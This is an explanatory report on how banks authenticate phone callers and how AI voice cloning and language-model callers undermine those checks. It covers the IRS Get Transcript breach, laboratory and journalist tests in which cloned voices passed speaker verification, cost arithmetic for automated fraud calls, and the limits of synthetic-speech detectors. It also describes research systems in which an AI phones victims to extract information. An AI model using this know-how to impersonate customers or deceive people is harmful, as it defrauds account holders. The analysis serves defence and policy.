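# Bank and call-centre authentication when AI can impersonate customers cheaply

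## How a bank decides who is calling, and what AI changes

Caller authentication is the set of checks that a bank, or any organisation with a call centre, uses to decide whether the person on the phone is the customer whose account they want to use. The checks are needed because the agent hears a voice and sees a number on a screen, and both can be faked. For most of the history of telephone banking, an impersonator had to gather the customer's details, sound plausible and stay on the line for perhaps ten minutes to attack a single account. Software can now do most of that, in something close to the customer's own voice, for about a dollar a call.

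People often use "verifying identity" for three different tasks. *Identity proofing* establishes a person's real-world identity, usually once. A bank does it when it opens an account, typically by examining a passport or driving licence. *Authentication* checks that a returning caller is the customer already on record. It cannot correct bad proofing, so a fraudster who opened an account with a forged passport can pass authentication for years. *Account recovery* restores access for a customer who has lost the usual means of authentication, for example by forgetting a password or losing a phone. Recovery is harder because the bank cannot use its normal checks, so it relies on weaker evidence or repeats some of the proofing.

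Security engineers sort evidence of identity into three "factors": something the customer knows (a password, a PIN, a mother's maiden name), something the customer holds (a phone, a bank card) and a physical trait (a fingerprint, a face, a voice). Multi-factor authentication requires evidence from at least two of these categories, so a password plus a security question is still only one factor. Combining categories helps because a thief who buys a file of leaked passwords does not also get the customers' phones.

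Authentication categories are harder to separate over the phone because a call carries only sound and keypad tones. Customers usually prove that they hold a particular phone by reading out a number the bank has just sent to it, and anyone else who learns the number in time can do the same. The bank also receives a caller's voice as an audio signal, which a computer can generate.

### One call, from the menu to the transfer

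Suppose a customer calls to send $2,000 to someone they have never paid before. Banks use different checks in different orders, but a fairly full version of the call goes like this.

When a call comes in, the bank's system looks for an account with the caller's number on file. A match is convenient but weak evidence, since callers can falsify the number displayed. The FBI's public notice *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) advises bank customers not to trust caller ID, and the same caution applies to banks.

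The caller keys in an account or card number at the phone menu. The menu or an agent then asks for things the customer should know, such as a date of birth, an address, a memorable word agreed when the account was opened, or perhaps the amount of a recent payment. Some banks also run a voice check, in which software scores how closely the caller's speech matches a voiceprint, a stored numerical summary of the customer's voice. The bank accepts callers who score above a threshold it chooses. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers who have a cold or a bad line.

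Because the payment goes to a new recipient, the bank may now text a one-time code to the phone number on file and have the caller read it back. The agent also uses their own judgement. They can notice when a caller hesitates over their own address, place the call on hold, or hang up and ring the customer back on the number in the records. This judgement may be a weak defence against synthetic speech. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the United Arab Emirates, which came to light in October 2021, in which a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after a call in the cloned voice of a company executive the manager had spoken to before.

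A failed check does not necessarily end the call. Customers often forget their memorable words or change their phones, and a bank that shut them all out would lose them. So the agent offers a reset, which honest customers see as good service. The caller answers a few different questions and can then choose a new passcode or register a new phone number, which will receive future codes.

Once the transfer goes through, there is little time to undo it. According to the FBI notice, thieves who take over an account quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets.

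### What AI supplies to the impostor

AI's most discussed contribution is the cloned voice, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. According to Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, a guide published by the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs, an "instant" clone needs around a minute of speech and is ready in moments. ElevenLabs accepts as little as ten seconds in total. A voicemail greeting can come close to that, and a video on social media often exceeds it. For its slower "professional" clones, which need at least half an hour of audio, the company compares the samples with a fresh recording of the person. For instant clones, the user only has to confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. The company's terms forbid cloning without consent, but a user willing to lie can still tick the box. Cloned voices have passed banks' voice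 checks in tests.

A language model supplies the conversation. It can answer an unexpected question at once, keep a story consistent and stay polite through a long hold. In *ViKing* and *ScamAgent*, two research systems summarised in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the AI calls the victim. *ViKing* joins a language model to speech synthesis and a phone line, and in controlled experiments it extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. The same technique could be used to call a bank while posing as a customer.

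AI also helps impersonators prepare. Breached databases, old addresses and family posts on social media contain many of the answers to knowledge questions, but the information is scattered and messy. A model can assemble it into a profile of one customer far faster than a person can.

AI can also make many calls at once, while a human impostor holds one conversation at a time. In November 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells automated phone agents as well as voices, allowed between 4 and 40 simultaneous calls, depending on the subscription. At ten minutes a call, 40 lines can handle 240 calls an hour.

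Criminals also attack proofing. In a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin described criminals using deepfakes (synthetic video or images of a person) to pass identity checks when opening accounts.

### When an impostor's call pays

A simple inequality captures why the price of a call matters. Let *p* be the chance that a call succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, and *c* the cost of making it. The call pays on average when

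*p* × *G* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *G*.

For example, if *G* is $2,000 and a call costs $8, the impostor needs a success rate above 0.4%, or one call in 250, to make a profit. If the call costs $1, the break-even rate falls to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a bank's checks stop all but one impostor in a thousand, a thousand calls bring in $2,000 on average. Against the same checks, the fraud therefore loses $6,000 at $8 a call but makes $1,000 at $1 a call.

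Market prices are close to these illustrative ones. Offshore call-centre agents, a stand-in for the human caller, cost $0.30 to $0.80 a minute according to *Retell AI at $60M/year up 650% YoY*, by the investment research firm Sacra, so ten minutes cost $3 to $8. For the automated caller, ElevenLabs charged $0.08 a minute in November 2026, or $0.80 for ten minutes. An outgoing US call over Twilio (2026), a company that rents phone lines to software, adds $0.014 a minute, which brings the total to $0.94. Commercial use of an instant voice clone requires ElevenLabs' Starter plan or above, according to the company's *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*. The Starter plan costs $6 a month and a local phone number from Twilio costs $1.15 a month, which together add about seven cents a call over a hundred calls. A competitor, Retell AI, advertises $0.07 to $0.31 a minute, although its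 price list also includes one language model that costs $0.50 a minute by itself.

The criminal's gain can also be estimated from published figures. UK Finance counted 2,904 cases of telephone banking fraud in 2025, in which a criminal got into a customer's telephone banking and moved money out. Losses totalled £7.9 million, or about £2,720 a case. That is roughly $3,650 at the exchange rate that Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) applied to the same statistics.

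| Ten-minute call | Cost | Break-even success rate, *G* = $2,000 | Break-even success rate, *G* = $3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore human agent, high (Sacra) | $8.00 | 0.40% | 0.22% |
| Offshore human agent, low (Sacra) | $3.00 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| Automated agent, top of advertised range (Retell AI) | $3.10 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Automated agent plus phone line (ElevenLabs, Twilio) | $0.94 | 0.05% | 0.03% |

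These numbers are rough, and some of them make fraud look more profitable than it is. UK Finance's losses include money that banks later recovered, and thieves have to pay the people who launder the proceeds, so the real *G* is smaller. The prices also leave out leaked data, failed preparation and the risk of arrest. On the other hand, human callers may cost criminals less than Sacra's figures suggest. Investment-scam operations in Southeast Asia use trafficking victims as forced labour, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Where labour is that cheap, automation saves less per call, though it still lets criminals imitate the customer's voice and use any language the model supports.

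The inequality also shows which customers AI exposes. If one call in a thousand succeeds, a call costing $8 is profitable only when a success yields more than $8,000, while a call costing $1 is profitable above $1,000. Rich accounts were always worth a skilled impostor's time, and cheap calls make ordinary accounts worth attacking too. A limit on failed attempts per account does little against a caller who tries each account once.

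### What the loss figures measure

The FBI's annual figures for 2025 include a category for AI-related complaints, which its tables for the previous two years did not have. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in all reported losses. Most of the AI-related losses were unrelated to calls to banks. Investment scams accounted for $632.0 million and identity theft for $1.6 million. "Distress" scams, in which a caller may use the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

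Account takeover is more relevant here. The FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for the year, but did not separate out the cases that involved AI. The average loss of about $76,500 per complaint is far above the British figure for telephone banking. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American complaints include businesses, payroll accounts and online logins, and people are more likely to file a complaint about a large loss.

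An AI label that relies on victims to notice the AI will miss many cases. The FBI thinks that many people who lose money to investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. Customers are even less able to detect AI when a caller impersonates them to their bank, because they are not on the call. They find out when the money has gone, and only the bank has a recording that might reveal a synthetic voice. The FBI's annual report has no separate figure for cloned voices used on banks.

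The British figures come closest to measuring callers who pose as customers. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to the lowest loss and the lowest number of cases that UK Finance has ever reported. In 2016 the loss was £29.6 million over 10,495 cases. UK Finance attributes the fall to voice biometrics and adds that customers now use telephone banking less. This is evidence against the idea that cloned voices were already emptying accounts on a large scale in 2025. It does not show how many impostors tried, because UK Finance counts only cases in which money was lost.

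Claims about attempted voice fraud come mostly from companies with something to sell. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) wrote in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025 and that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Both work for a fraud-detection firm and gave no source for either number. They also conceded that many institutions still regard deepfake voice fraud as "emerging rather than fully operational". Attempts could be rising while losses fall if the checks are working for now.

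Estimates and forecasts are less directly supported by evidence. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the corresponding losses reported to the FBI, so they depend on an assumption about how many victims never file a complaint. Goldstein and Sattar expect the cost of running large generative models to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and the end of the decade. If that happens, *c* will fall again, but a lower cost would not itself be evidence of greater losses.

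### Three tests for any check

A bank has little influence over *c*, which the market sets. It can limit *G*, for instance by capping transfers to new recipients, but its main defence is to lower *p*. An impostor can raise *p* against a given check in different ways, so it is useful to ask the same questions about every method.

An impostor can perfectly copy a date of birth or any other fact that has leaked. In its notice, the FBI warns that people who post a pet's name, their schools or family details may be giving away the answers to their security questions. An impostor can also copy a voice well enough to be a worry, but cannot copy a random code that the bank generated ten seconds ago.

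*Can an impostor talk the customer into relaying it?* The same random code protects poorly against this. In the takeovers that the FBI describes, the criminal rings the customer, poses as the bank's fraud department and reports suspicious transactions, in some cases purchases of firearms. Sometimes a second criminal joins in as a police officer. The frightened customer reads out the login details and the code, and the criminal uses them on the bank's real website. The bank's check works as designed, because the code is genuine and came from the customer's phone. UK Finance reports the same trick with card payments, where criminals use the codes to add a victim's card to their own digital wallet. Systems like *ViKing* make these calls cheaper too, so the arithmetic above also applies to calls that deceive customers.

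An impostor may be able to get around a bank's authentication check by asking for a reset. The criminals in the FBI's account use their stolen login to start a password reset, which locks the owner out. An impostor without a login can instead call the bank, say the old phone is lost, and go through the process meant for customers who really have lost theirs. If a bank requires a hardware security key from every caller but replaces lost keys for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth and address, an impostor needs only those two details.

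## Knowledge questions: the IRS transcript breach and the leaks that followed

Knowledge questions authenticate a caller by personal facts that a stranger should not know. A *static* question has an answer that the customer and the bank agreed in advance, such as a memorable word or the name of a first school. For a *dynamic* question, software picks a fact from existing records, often a credit file, and asks something like "Which of these four streets have you lived on?" or "How much is your monthly car payment?" Security staff call dynamic questions "out-of-wallet" questions because a stolen wallet would not contain the answers.

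Both kinds suited call centres because an agent can ask a question over any phone line at almost no cost, and the customer needs no device. Dynamic questions also need no enrolment, so an organisation can use them with someone it has never dealt with, which made them attractive for identity proofing and account recovery too.

### Static questions: easy to guess, easy to forget

The largest body of evidence on static questions comes from a 2015 study in which Joseph Bonneau and colleagues analysed hundreds of millions of answers that people had set for recovering their Google accounts. An attacker who guessed "pizza" would have matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users on the first try. With ten guesses, an attacker could have found the city of birth of 39% of Korean-speaking users.

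About 40% of account owners could not remember the answers to their own knowledge questions when they needed them, and 37% of the people surveyed had given false answers, according to a summary in *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of how websites help users who have lost a second factor. Bonneau and colleagues found that giving false answers made answers easier to guess overall, because people tend to invent the same few, even though a false answer seems a sensible precaution against anyone who knows the truth. People also forget the answers they invent, as *Web password recovery* (2018) points out.

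True, ordinary answers are easy to remember but also easy to find or guess. *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication* (2017) describes an older test on 86 undergraduates at Massey University in New Zealand, who recalled 80% of their answers to personal questions. The guessing rate was 39.5%. Extra randomness makes a secret harder to guess but also harder to remember. In one experiment cited in *A Serious Game Design* (2017), software inserted two random characters into passwords that people had chosen, and the share they could remember fell to 25%.

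Most of this research concerns websites, where a typed answer has to match the stored one. A call-centre agent can accept a nearly correct answer or offer a hint, which helps both forgetful customers and impostors.

### What the Get Transcript screens asked

Dynamic questions seemed to solve the memory problem, since nobody has to choose or store an answer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, relied on them for Get Transcript, a web service it opened in January 2014. Taxpayers used it to download summaries of their past returns, including their income, employers and dependants' Social Security numbers. Its questions were the kind that call-centre agents read out, and its failure is unusually well documented because the IRS logged every attempt.

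An applicant first typed in an email address and entered a code that the IRS sent there. The code proved little about the applicant's identity, because the applicant chose the address. The applicant then entered a name, Social Security number, date of birth, filing status and home address, and answered four multiple-choice questions. The credit bureau Equifax generated these from the named person's credit file, on topics such as old addresses and the amounts and dates of loans. At a hearing on 2 June 2015, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Internal Revenue Service Data Theft Affecting Taxpayer Information* (2016), the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, gave the monthly mortgage payment as an example.

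Two months before the IRS noticed anything wrong, the journalist Brian Krebs explained how weak the last security check was. In KrebsOnSecurity's *Sign Up at irs.gov Before Crooks Do It For You* (2015), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver described taking the test twice on his own records. It had four questions with four options each, so someone guessing at random had a one in 256 chance of passing. Weaver found his old addresses on Spokeo, a people-search site, and the details of his house on Zillow, a property site, including when it was built, which he could not remember himself. He estimated that this public data alone raised a guesser's chance to one in four on his first test and one in 16 on his second, and that a little more searching would remove the need to guess.

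Krebs noted that the website where Americans order their free credit reports used the same procedure. A thief who passed it would receive the file the questions were drawn from, and could use that file to answer dynamic questions elsewhere.

His article also described one victim, Michael Kasper, whose tax return the IRS rejected because someone had already filed one in his name. When Kasper tried to get a transcript, he found that a stranger had registered with his Social Security number and an unknown email address. The false return copied his wages from the year before and claimed a refund of $8,936. Kasper believed, but could not prove, that the figures came from his own transcript.

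### How the thieves got through

On 14 May 2015 IRS security staff noticed many undeliverable emails, which turned out to be bounced confirmation codes. At first they suspected an attempt to overwhelm the site. Within days they had traced the emails to unauthorised attempts to access taxpayers' records, and on 21 May the IRS took Get Transcript offline.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the tax agency's watchdog, later published the results for the first batch of suspicious attempts in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially…* (2016). Of 224,688 attempts, 151,943 got past the screen of personal details, and 124,870 of those also answered the credit-file questions correctly. So 82% of the attempts by thieves who already held a person's basic details passed the questions that only that person should have been able to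 answer.

*Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (TIGTA, 2016) reports an IRS estimate that about 22% of honest taxpayers could not get through the process. About 78% of genuine users therefore passed, compared with 56% of the impostors in the first batch (124,870 of 224,688). If one applicant in ten was an impostor, about 7% of the people admitted were impostors. The calculation is rough, because some of the thieves' failures were system errors and the 22% is itself an estimate. It also applies only to thieves who came with stolen data, since the questions would have worked far better against someone who knew nothing about the taxpayer.

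Some of the activity was automated. TIGTA found transactions too fast for a human user, and in July 2014, ten months before the discovery, one user tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours and eventually succeeded. At Weaver's odds of one in 256, a program guessing blindly on a fresh set of questions each time would have a 97% chance of passing at least once in 902 tries. The IRS had recorded the burst of attempts, and its rules classed such bursts as suspicious, but staff were not producing the reports that would have shown it. When they tried to analyse the logs in Excel, the program could not handle the millions of records.

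### How the count rose

The IRS first announced that thieves had reached the records of about 100,000 taxpayers. Over the next 16 months the estimate grew sevenfold.

| Date | Accounts apparently opened by thieves | How investigators found them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | about 104,000 | attempts from suspicious email domains |
| August 2015 | about 220,000 more | other accounts tried from email addresses seen in the first group |
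| May 2016 | 355,262 more | TIGTA's search for patterns such as one email address used on ten or more accounts |
| September 2016 | about 724,000 in all | combined estimate by the IRS, with TIGTA's help |

The IRS revised its figures over time, so the first three rows do not add up to the last. It had missed the third group because it did not treat a single odd feature, such as a shared email address, as enough to indicate theft. Some sharing was innocent, since a family or a tax preparer might use one address for several people. But TIGTA found 28 email addresses that had each been used on more than 1,000 accounts. By January 2016, the IRS had recorded identity theft against 28% of the 620,931 taxpayers whom TIGTA had added to the list of possible targets.

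Estimates of the money lost also rose. In June 2015 Koskinen told senators that thieves might have filed 13,000 false returns and collected $39 million. By September 2016 the IRS had linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent returns to the breach. It had stopped $1.55 billion in refunds but paid out $490 million on 63,000 returns, or nearly $7,800 each. Thieves wanted the transcripts because they could use them to file returns that looked like the victims' own.

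### What replaced the questions

The IRS had rated the risk of impersonation on Get Transcript as low, so it had asked only for things an applicant knew. When it reopened the service in June 2016, the IRS (2016) required an email address, a phone that could receive text messages, and a number from a credit card or certain loans. Returning users had to enter a texted code every time they logged in. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported that the phone account had to be in the taxpayer's name, so a thief could not simply use their own phone. The IRS expected an even higher share of honest taxpayers to fail the new checks than the old ones. Those who failed could still have a transcript mailed to their address on record, which took five to ten days.

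Since June 2021 the IRS has used a private company, ID.me, to check a photo identity document and usually a selfie for its most sensitive online services, according to *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies. GAO criticised the IRS for having no measurable goals for the scheme, which makes it hard to tell how many impostors it stops. Work on adding Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, paused in December 2025, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. By December 2026 the IRS accepted an account with either provider.

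### Where the answers come from

Koskinen told the Senate committee that the 2015 thieves had stolen the identities from sources outside the IRS before they used Get Transcript. The supply of stolen personal data has grown since then.

In September 2017 Equifax, the company that had generated the IRS's questions, disclosed that intruders had stolen records, later found to cover about 147 million people. The thieves took names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth and addresses, four of the five items that Get Transcript asked for on its second screen. They also took some driving licence numbers. Equifax said the intruders had not reached its main credit-file databases, so the stolen data was less useful for answering questions about loans.

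In 2024, a hacker offered a file of some 2.9 billion records leaked from National Public Data, an American company that sold background checks. The records included names, Social Security numbers and postal addresses. One person could have a separate record for each past address, so the file covered fewer people than records. Errors and duplicates also made it less useful than its size suggests. Even so, a list of someone's old addresses can help an impostor answer when an agent asks which of four streets the caller has lived on.

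Two disclosures in 2025 were smaller but involved data that call centres use to verify callers. TransUnion, another of the big American credit bureaus, reported the theft of names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers belonging to more than 4.4 million people. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy the records of about 70,000 customers, including addresses, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, balances and transaction histories. Banks often treat a question about a recent transaction as safer than one about a date of birth, because old leaks cannot contain the answer, but an insider with access to customer records can sell recent transaction details too.

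A customer can replace a leaked password but not a date of birth or a former address. Each leak therefore adds to the earlier ones, and a thief can combine them by matching Social Security numbers.

### Agencies that kept asking

Two years after the Equifax breach, GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) examined how six federal agencies checked people who applied for services online. Only the IRS, for Get Transcript, and the General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, had stopped using credit-file questions, although NIST, the US standards body, had effectively ruled out the method for sensitive services in 2017. The Department of Veterans Affairs still used the questions for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to cut back but had no specific plans, and the agency that runs Medicare had no plans to do so. Nick Marinos, who led the review, said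 in an interview with GAO that data breaches had made the questions "ineffective".

The agencies kept the questions because alternatives cost more and some applicants had no mobile phone to verify. Medicare's parent department disagreed with GAO, arguing that the other methods would not work for the people it served. It later changed its mind, and in October 2023 it produced a plan to stop using the questions. GAO now lists all six recommendations from its report as implemented. The Postal Service replaced the questions on Informed Delivery, its mail-preview service, but Medicare, Social Security and Veterans Affairs met the recommendation by producing plans to stop using them.

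Authentication has changed less on phone lines than on websites. Banks rarely publish what their agents ask, but the IRS does. Under its *Centralized Authentication Policy* (2025), staff identify an individual caller by taxpayer number, name, address and date of birth. A caller who gets only the address or the date of birth wrong can still pass by answering further questions. In the version for collection staff, these can cover a spouse's or child's date of birth, the income on the last return, the caller's employers and the expected refund to within $100. Staff are supposed to avoid facts that an outsider could easily find or guess, yet a stolen transcript would contain several of the facts they can ask for, including income, employers and banks. A taxpayer may therefore need photo identification to see a record on the website but only remembered facts to discuss it by phone.

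According to TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers' Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines Needs to Be…* (2025), impostors repeatedly called the IRS phone lines for businesses and tax professionals as part of a scheme to claim false payroll-tax refunds. Investigators found more than $93 million in fraudulent refund cheques made out to 20 businesses. They stopped most of the cheques, but at least $2.7 million was paid. An IRS representative could change an address after the caller confirmed the old one. The agency also had to send notices to both addresses, but the fraudsters knew about those notices.

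TIGTA blamed staff who had not followed the checks, so the case does not show how well the questions work when agents ask them properly. Having many agents answer the same line was also a weakness. Staff had recorded the fraudsters' early requests in the account notes, but agents who took later calls did not always read them. A caller whom one agent refuses can try another, and an automated caller can do so at little cost. In response, the IRS made training on caller authentication mandatory and reminded staff of the rules for changing addresses. After an earlier impersonation scheme, it had also given agents on the line for tax professionals a tool for verifying a representative's identity during the call.

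### What the questions are still good for

The case for knowledge questions is that they work for callers whom other methods exclude. A customer without a smartphone, a traveller whose phone has been stolen and a person who cannot hold a camera steady can all state their date of birth. The IRS expected its stricter 2016 replacement to turn away more honest users than the 22% who had failed the earlier checks. Any bank that drops the questions needs another route for callers who cannot use other methods, and a poorly designed one may be no safer than the questions.

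The questions can also serve as one signal among several. Bonneau and colleagues thought secret questions were still useful where the risk is low, and *Web password recovery* recommends combining them with other methods. A wrong answer is more informative than a right one, but it is still weak evidence of fraud because honest customers often get answers wrong too. The pattern of attempts can be more revealing, such as calls from one number about many accounts, or a caller who fails with one agent and returns minutes later with better answers. An agent can see such patterns only if the bank logs failed answers and shows them during the next call.

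How much a correct answer should allow depends on what an impostor could do next. A date of birth and an address may be enough for a caller who wants to block a lost card, since a false report causes little more than inconvenience, but they are a poor basis for resetting a passcode or changing the phone number on an account.

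## Voiceprints: tests with cloned voices, and detectors of synthetic speech

A voiceprint seems to avoid the main weaknesses of knowledge questions. Customers cannot forget their voices, and a thief who buys a file of old addresses does not get a recording with it. Callers need only a phone, and software can check their voices while they explain what they want. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) attributes the spread of voice checks in banking and elsewhere to their low cost and ease of use.

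People give away samples of their voice whenever they speak in public, record a voicemail greeting or answer a call from a stranger, and they cannot choose a new voice afterwards.

### How speaker verification works

Speaker verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to a particular person, here the customer whose account number the caller has keyed in. Before any bank uses the system, a developer trains a neural network on recordings of many people. The network learns to turn each recording into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that two recordings of the same person give similar lists, even when the words differ, and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones.

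The customer then *enrols* by supplying several samples of speech, and the bank stores the resulting embedding as the voiceprint. The bank has to be sure during enrolment that the speaker is the customer. If it relies on a date of birth and an address, an impostor who knows both can enrol their own voice, after which the system will accept the impostor and reject the customer.

When someone next calls about the account, the network makes an embedding of the new speech and the system compares it with the voiceprint. A common measure is cosine similarity:

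*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* is the voiceprint and *b* the new embedding. The top line multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of each list's overall size, so the score depends only on the pattern. With lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

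The bank accepts the caller if *s* reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores many pairs of recordings made by different people and calculates the false match rate, the share of pairs that score high enough to pass. A higher threshold lowers this rate but rejects more genuine customers.

Some banks ask every caller for the same phrase, and others score whatever the caller says. A fixed phrase is vulnerable to the oldest known attack, which is to play a recording of the genuine speaker. Researchers got past early systems this way in the 1990s, according to Kamel and colleagues. A bank can defeat a recording by asking for randomly chosen words, but text-to-speech software can say any words. Voice-conversion software changes a live speaker's voice into someone else's, so impostors can hold the conversation themselves.

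### Why the false match rate says little about clones

Suppose a bank sets its threshold so that a stranger who calls and speaks normally passes one time in 10,000, a false match rate of 0.01%. If a success is worth $2,000, each attempt brings in $0.20 on average, well below the $0.94 that an automated ten-minute call costs. On these numbers, the voice check alone makes the fraud unprofitable.

The developer measured the false match rate on people who were not trying to sound like the customer, so it describes how often two voices happen to resemble each other. Cloning software starts from the customer's own speech and tries to reproduce it, and developers commonly grade cloning tools with the same kind of similarity score that banks use. The chance that a clone passes therefore has to be measured with clones, not worked out from the false match rate.

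For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) picked 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women, from a public collection of recordings. They gave 20 minutes of each person's speech to three freely available cloning tools, and each tool produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person. They tested this speech on a speaker verifier with its threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

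| Cloning tool | How it works | Synthetic speech accepted | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | text to speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | text to speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | converts another person's speech | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful tool passed more than 4,000 times as often as a stranger speaking naturally. If 43.1% of attempts succeed and each success gains $2,000, an impostor who faces no other check gains about $860 per attempt on average.

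A stricter threshold would probably not help much. More than half of the GPT-SoVITS clips passed, with an average score of 0.598, while fewer than half of the RVC clips did, with an average of 0.558. If scores fell evenly on either side of their averages, the threshold was between those two figures. Raising it to 0.68 would still let through about half of the Bert-VITS2 clips. It would also turn away many genuine customers, since Hong and colleagues put the usual range for two genuine recordings of one person at 0.6 to 0.8.

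Retries also help the impostor. If each attempt had an independent 43.1% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. The attempts would not be fully independent, because a poor clone is likely to fail repeatedly, but an impostor can switch tools or make a new clone from a different recording.

Adding knowledge questions to a voiceprint check gives limited extra protection. In the IRS breach, thieves who already had a taxpayer's basic details passed the credit-file questions in 82% of attempts. If a cloned voice passes the voiceprint check 43% of the time and the two results are independent, a bank that requires both would admit about 35% of attempts by an impostor who had prepared for both.

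### How far the laboratory result carries over

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues describe the speaker verification systems they defeated as commercial, but they trained the verifier themselves, using ECAPA-TDNN, a published network design, and VoxCeleb, a public collection of more than a million speech clips. A product sold to banks might do better or worse, and might also include a separate detector of synthetic speech, which this part of the experiment left out.

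Twenty minutes of clear speech is a lot to obtain from an ordinary customer. A podcaster or company executive has probably published that much, but many people have published none. The tools can work with less. The researchers list GPT-SoVITS as needing between half a minute and two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of computing, although the experiment did not show how many clones would pass with so little material. An impostor can also collect speech by calling the customer and keeping them talking, which an automated caller can do cheaply.

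The experiment did not send the cloned speech over a phone line. Phone networks cut out the highest and lowest frequencies and compress the rest. This may hide flaws in a clone, but it also removes detail that the verifier uses to tell people apart, so it could raise or lower the success rate.

### Journalists against real banks

Two journalists have tested cloned voices on working bank systems, each using their own bank account. In 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice called the automated line of Lloyds Bank in Britain. Futurism reported that when the line asked why he was calling, Cox played a synthetic clip of his own voice asking to check his balance. He keyed in his date of birth, and the system then told him to say "my voice is my password". He played the cloned voice saying the phrase, and the system gave him access to the account. He could see his balance and a list of recent transactions and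 transfers, according to SC Magazine.

The test involved viewing an account but not paying a new recipient. A list of recent transactions is still useful to a thief, because agents sometimes ask callers about recent payments. An impostor could pass the voice check on the automated line, note the recent payments, and call again to speak to an agent.

Shari Vahl, a BBC consumer reporter, ran a similar test on two more British banks and described it in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. Devlin (2024) reported the test at the end of November 2024 in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*. The banks were Santander and Halifax, according to NCFA Canada, a financial-technology association. Both used the same phrase as Lloyds, and both accepted the clone.

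These tests fill some of the gaps in the laboratory study, since they used real products and real calls. Each involved a single voice, so they cannot give a success rate. The journalists also had advantages over a thief because they knew their own personal details and could record as much of their own speech as they liked.

Lloyds, which belongs to the same group as Halifax, replied to Cox that its voice check was optional, was one of several layers of security, and was safer than traditional knowledge questions. The last claim is right for ordinary fraudsters, because a thief with leaked data but no voice clone has a good chance of answering the questions and almost none of passing the voice check. The advantage is much smaller against an impostor with a good clone, and it disappears when a customer's voice is easier to find than the amount of their mortgage payment.

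British banks still used voice checks in 2025, and UK Finance credited voice biometrics with that year's fall in telephone banking fraud. The fall is compatible with the journalists' results, since a check can stop most criminals if few of them clone voices. The thefts most often cited as examples of voice cloning did not involve voiceprints. Kamel and colleagues mention a British energy executive who sent €220,000 to a fraudster in 2019 and an employee of the engineering firm Arup who paid out $25 million in 2024. In both cases the fake voices deceived a person who was entitled to make the payment.

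American opinion has turned against voiceprints faster. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference he was alarmed that some financial institutions, which he did not name, still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move large sums, because AI had defeated such checks. "Defeated" slightly overstates the measurements, since between 17% and 57% of the clones in the Mandarin experiment failed, but those failures offer little protection if a bank lets callers try again. NIST ruled out voice comparison in its 2025 guidelines on authentication.

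### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank that wants to keep its voice check can add a second program that estimates whether speech is synthetic, regardless of whose voice it resembles. These detectors look for traces that speech generators leave in the sound, for instance in the timing of the waves or in the frequencies that the mouth and throat normally shape.

Hong and colleagues also built a detector that combined XLS-R, a network already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, with AASIST, a program that classifies speech as genuine or synthetic. They trained the detector on real and cloned speech from 30 of their 50 speakers and tested it on ten others. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects genuine speech.

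| What the detector had to judge | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, cloned with the same three tools | 0.83% |
| The same test with background noise | 16.24% |
| The same noise, after training on artificially degraded speech | 2.55% |
| English speech from two 2021 detection contests | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Speech from eight tools absent from training | 24.84% |

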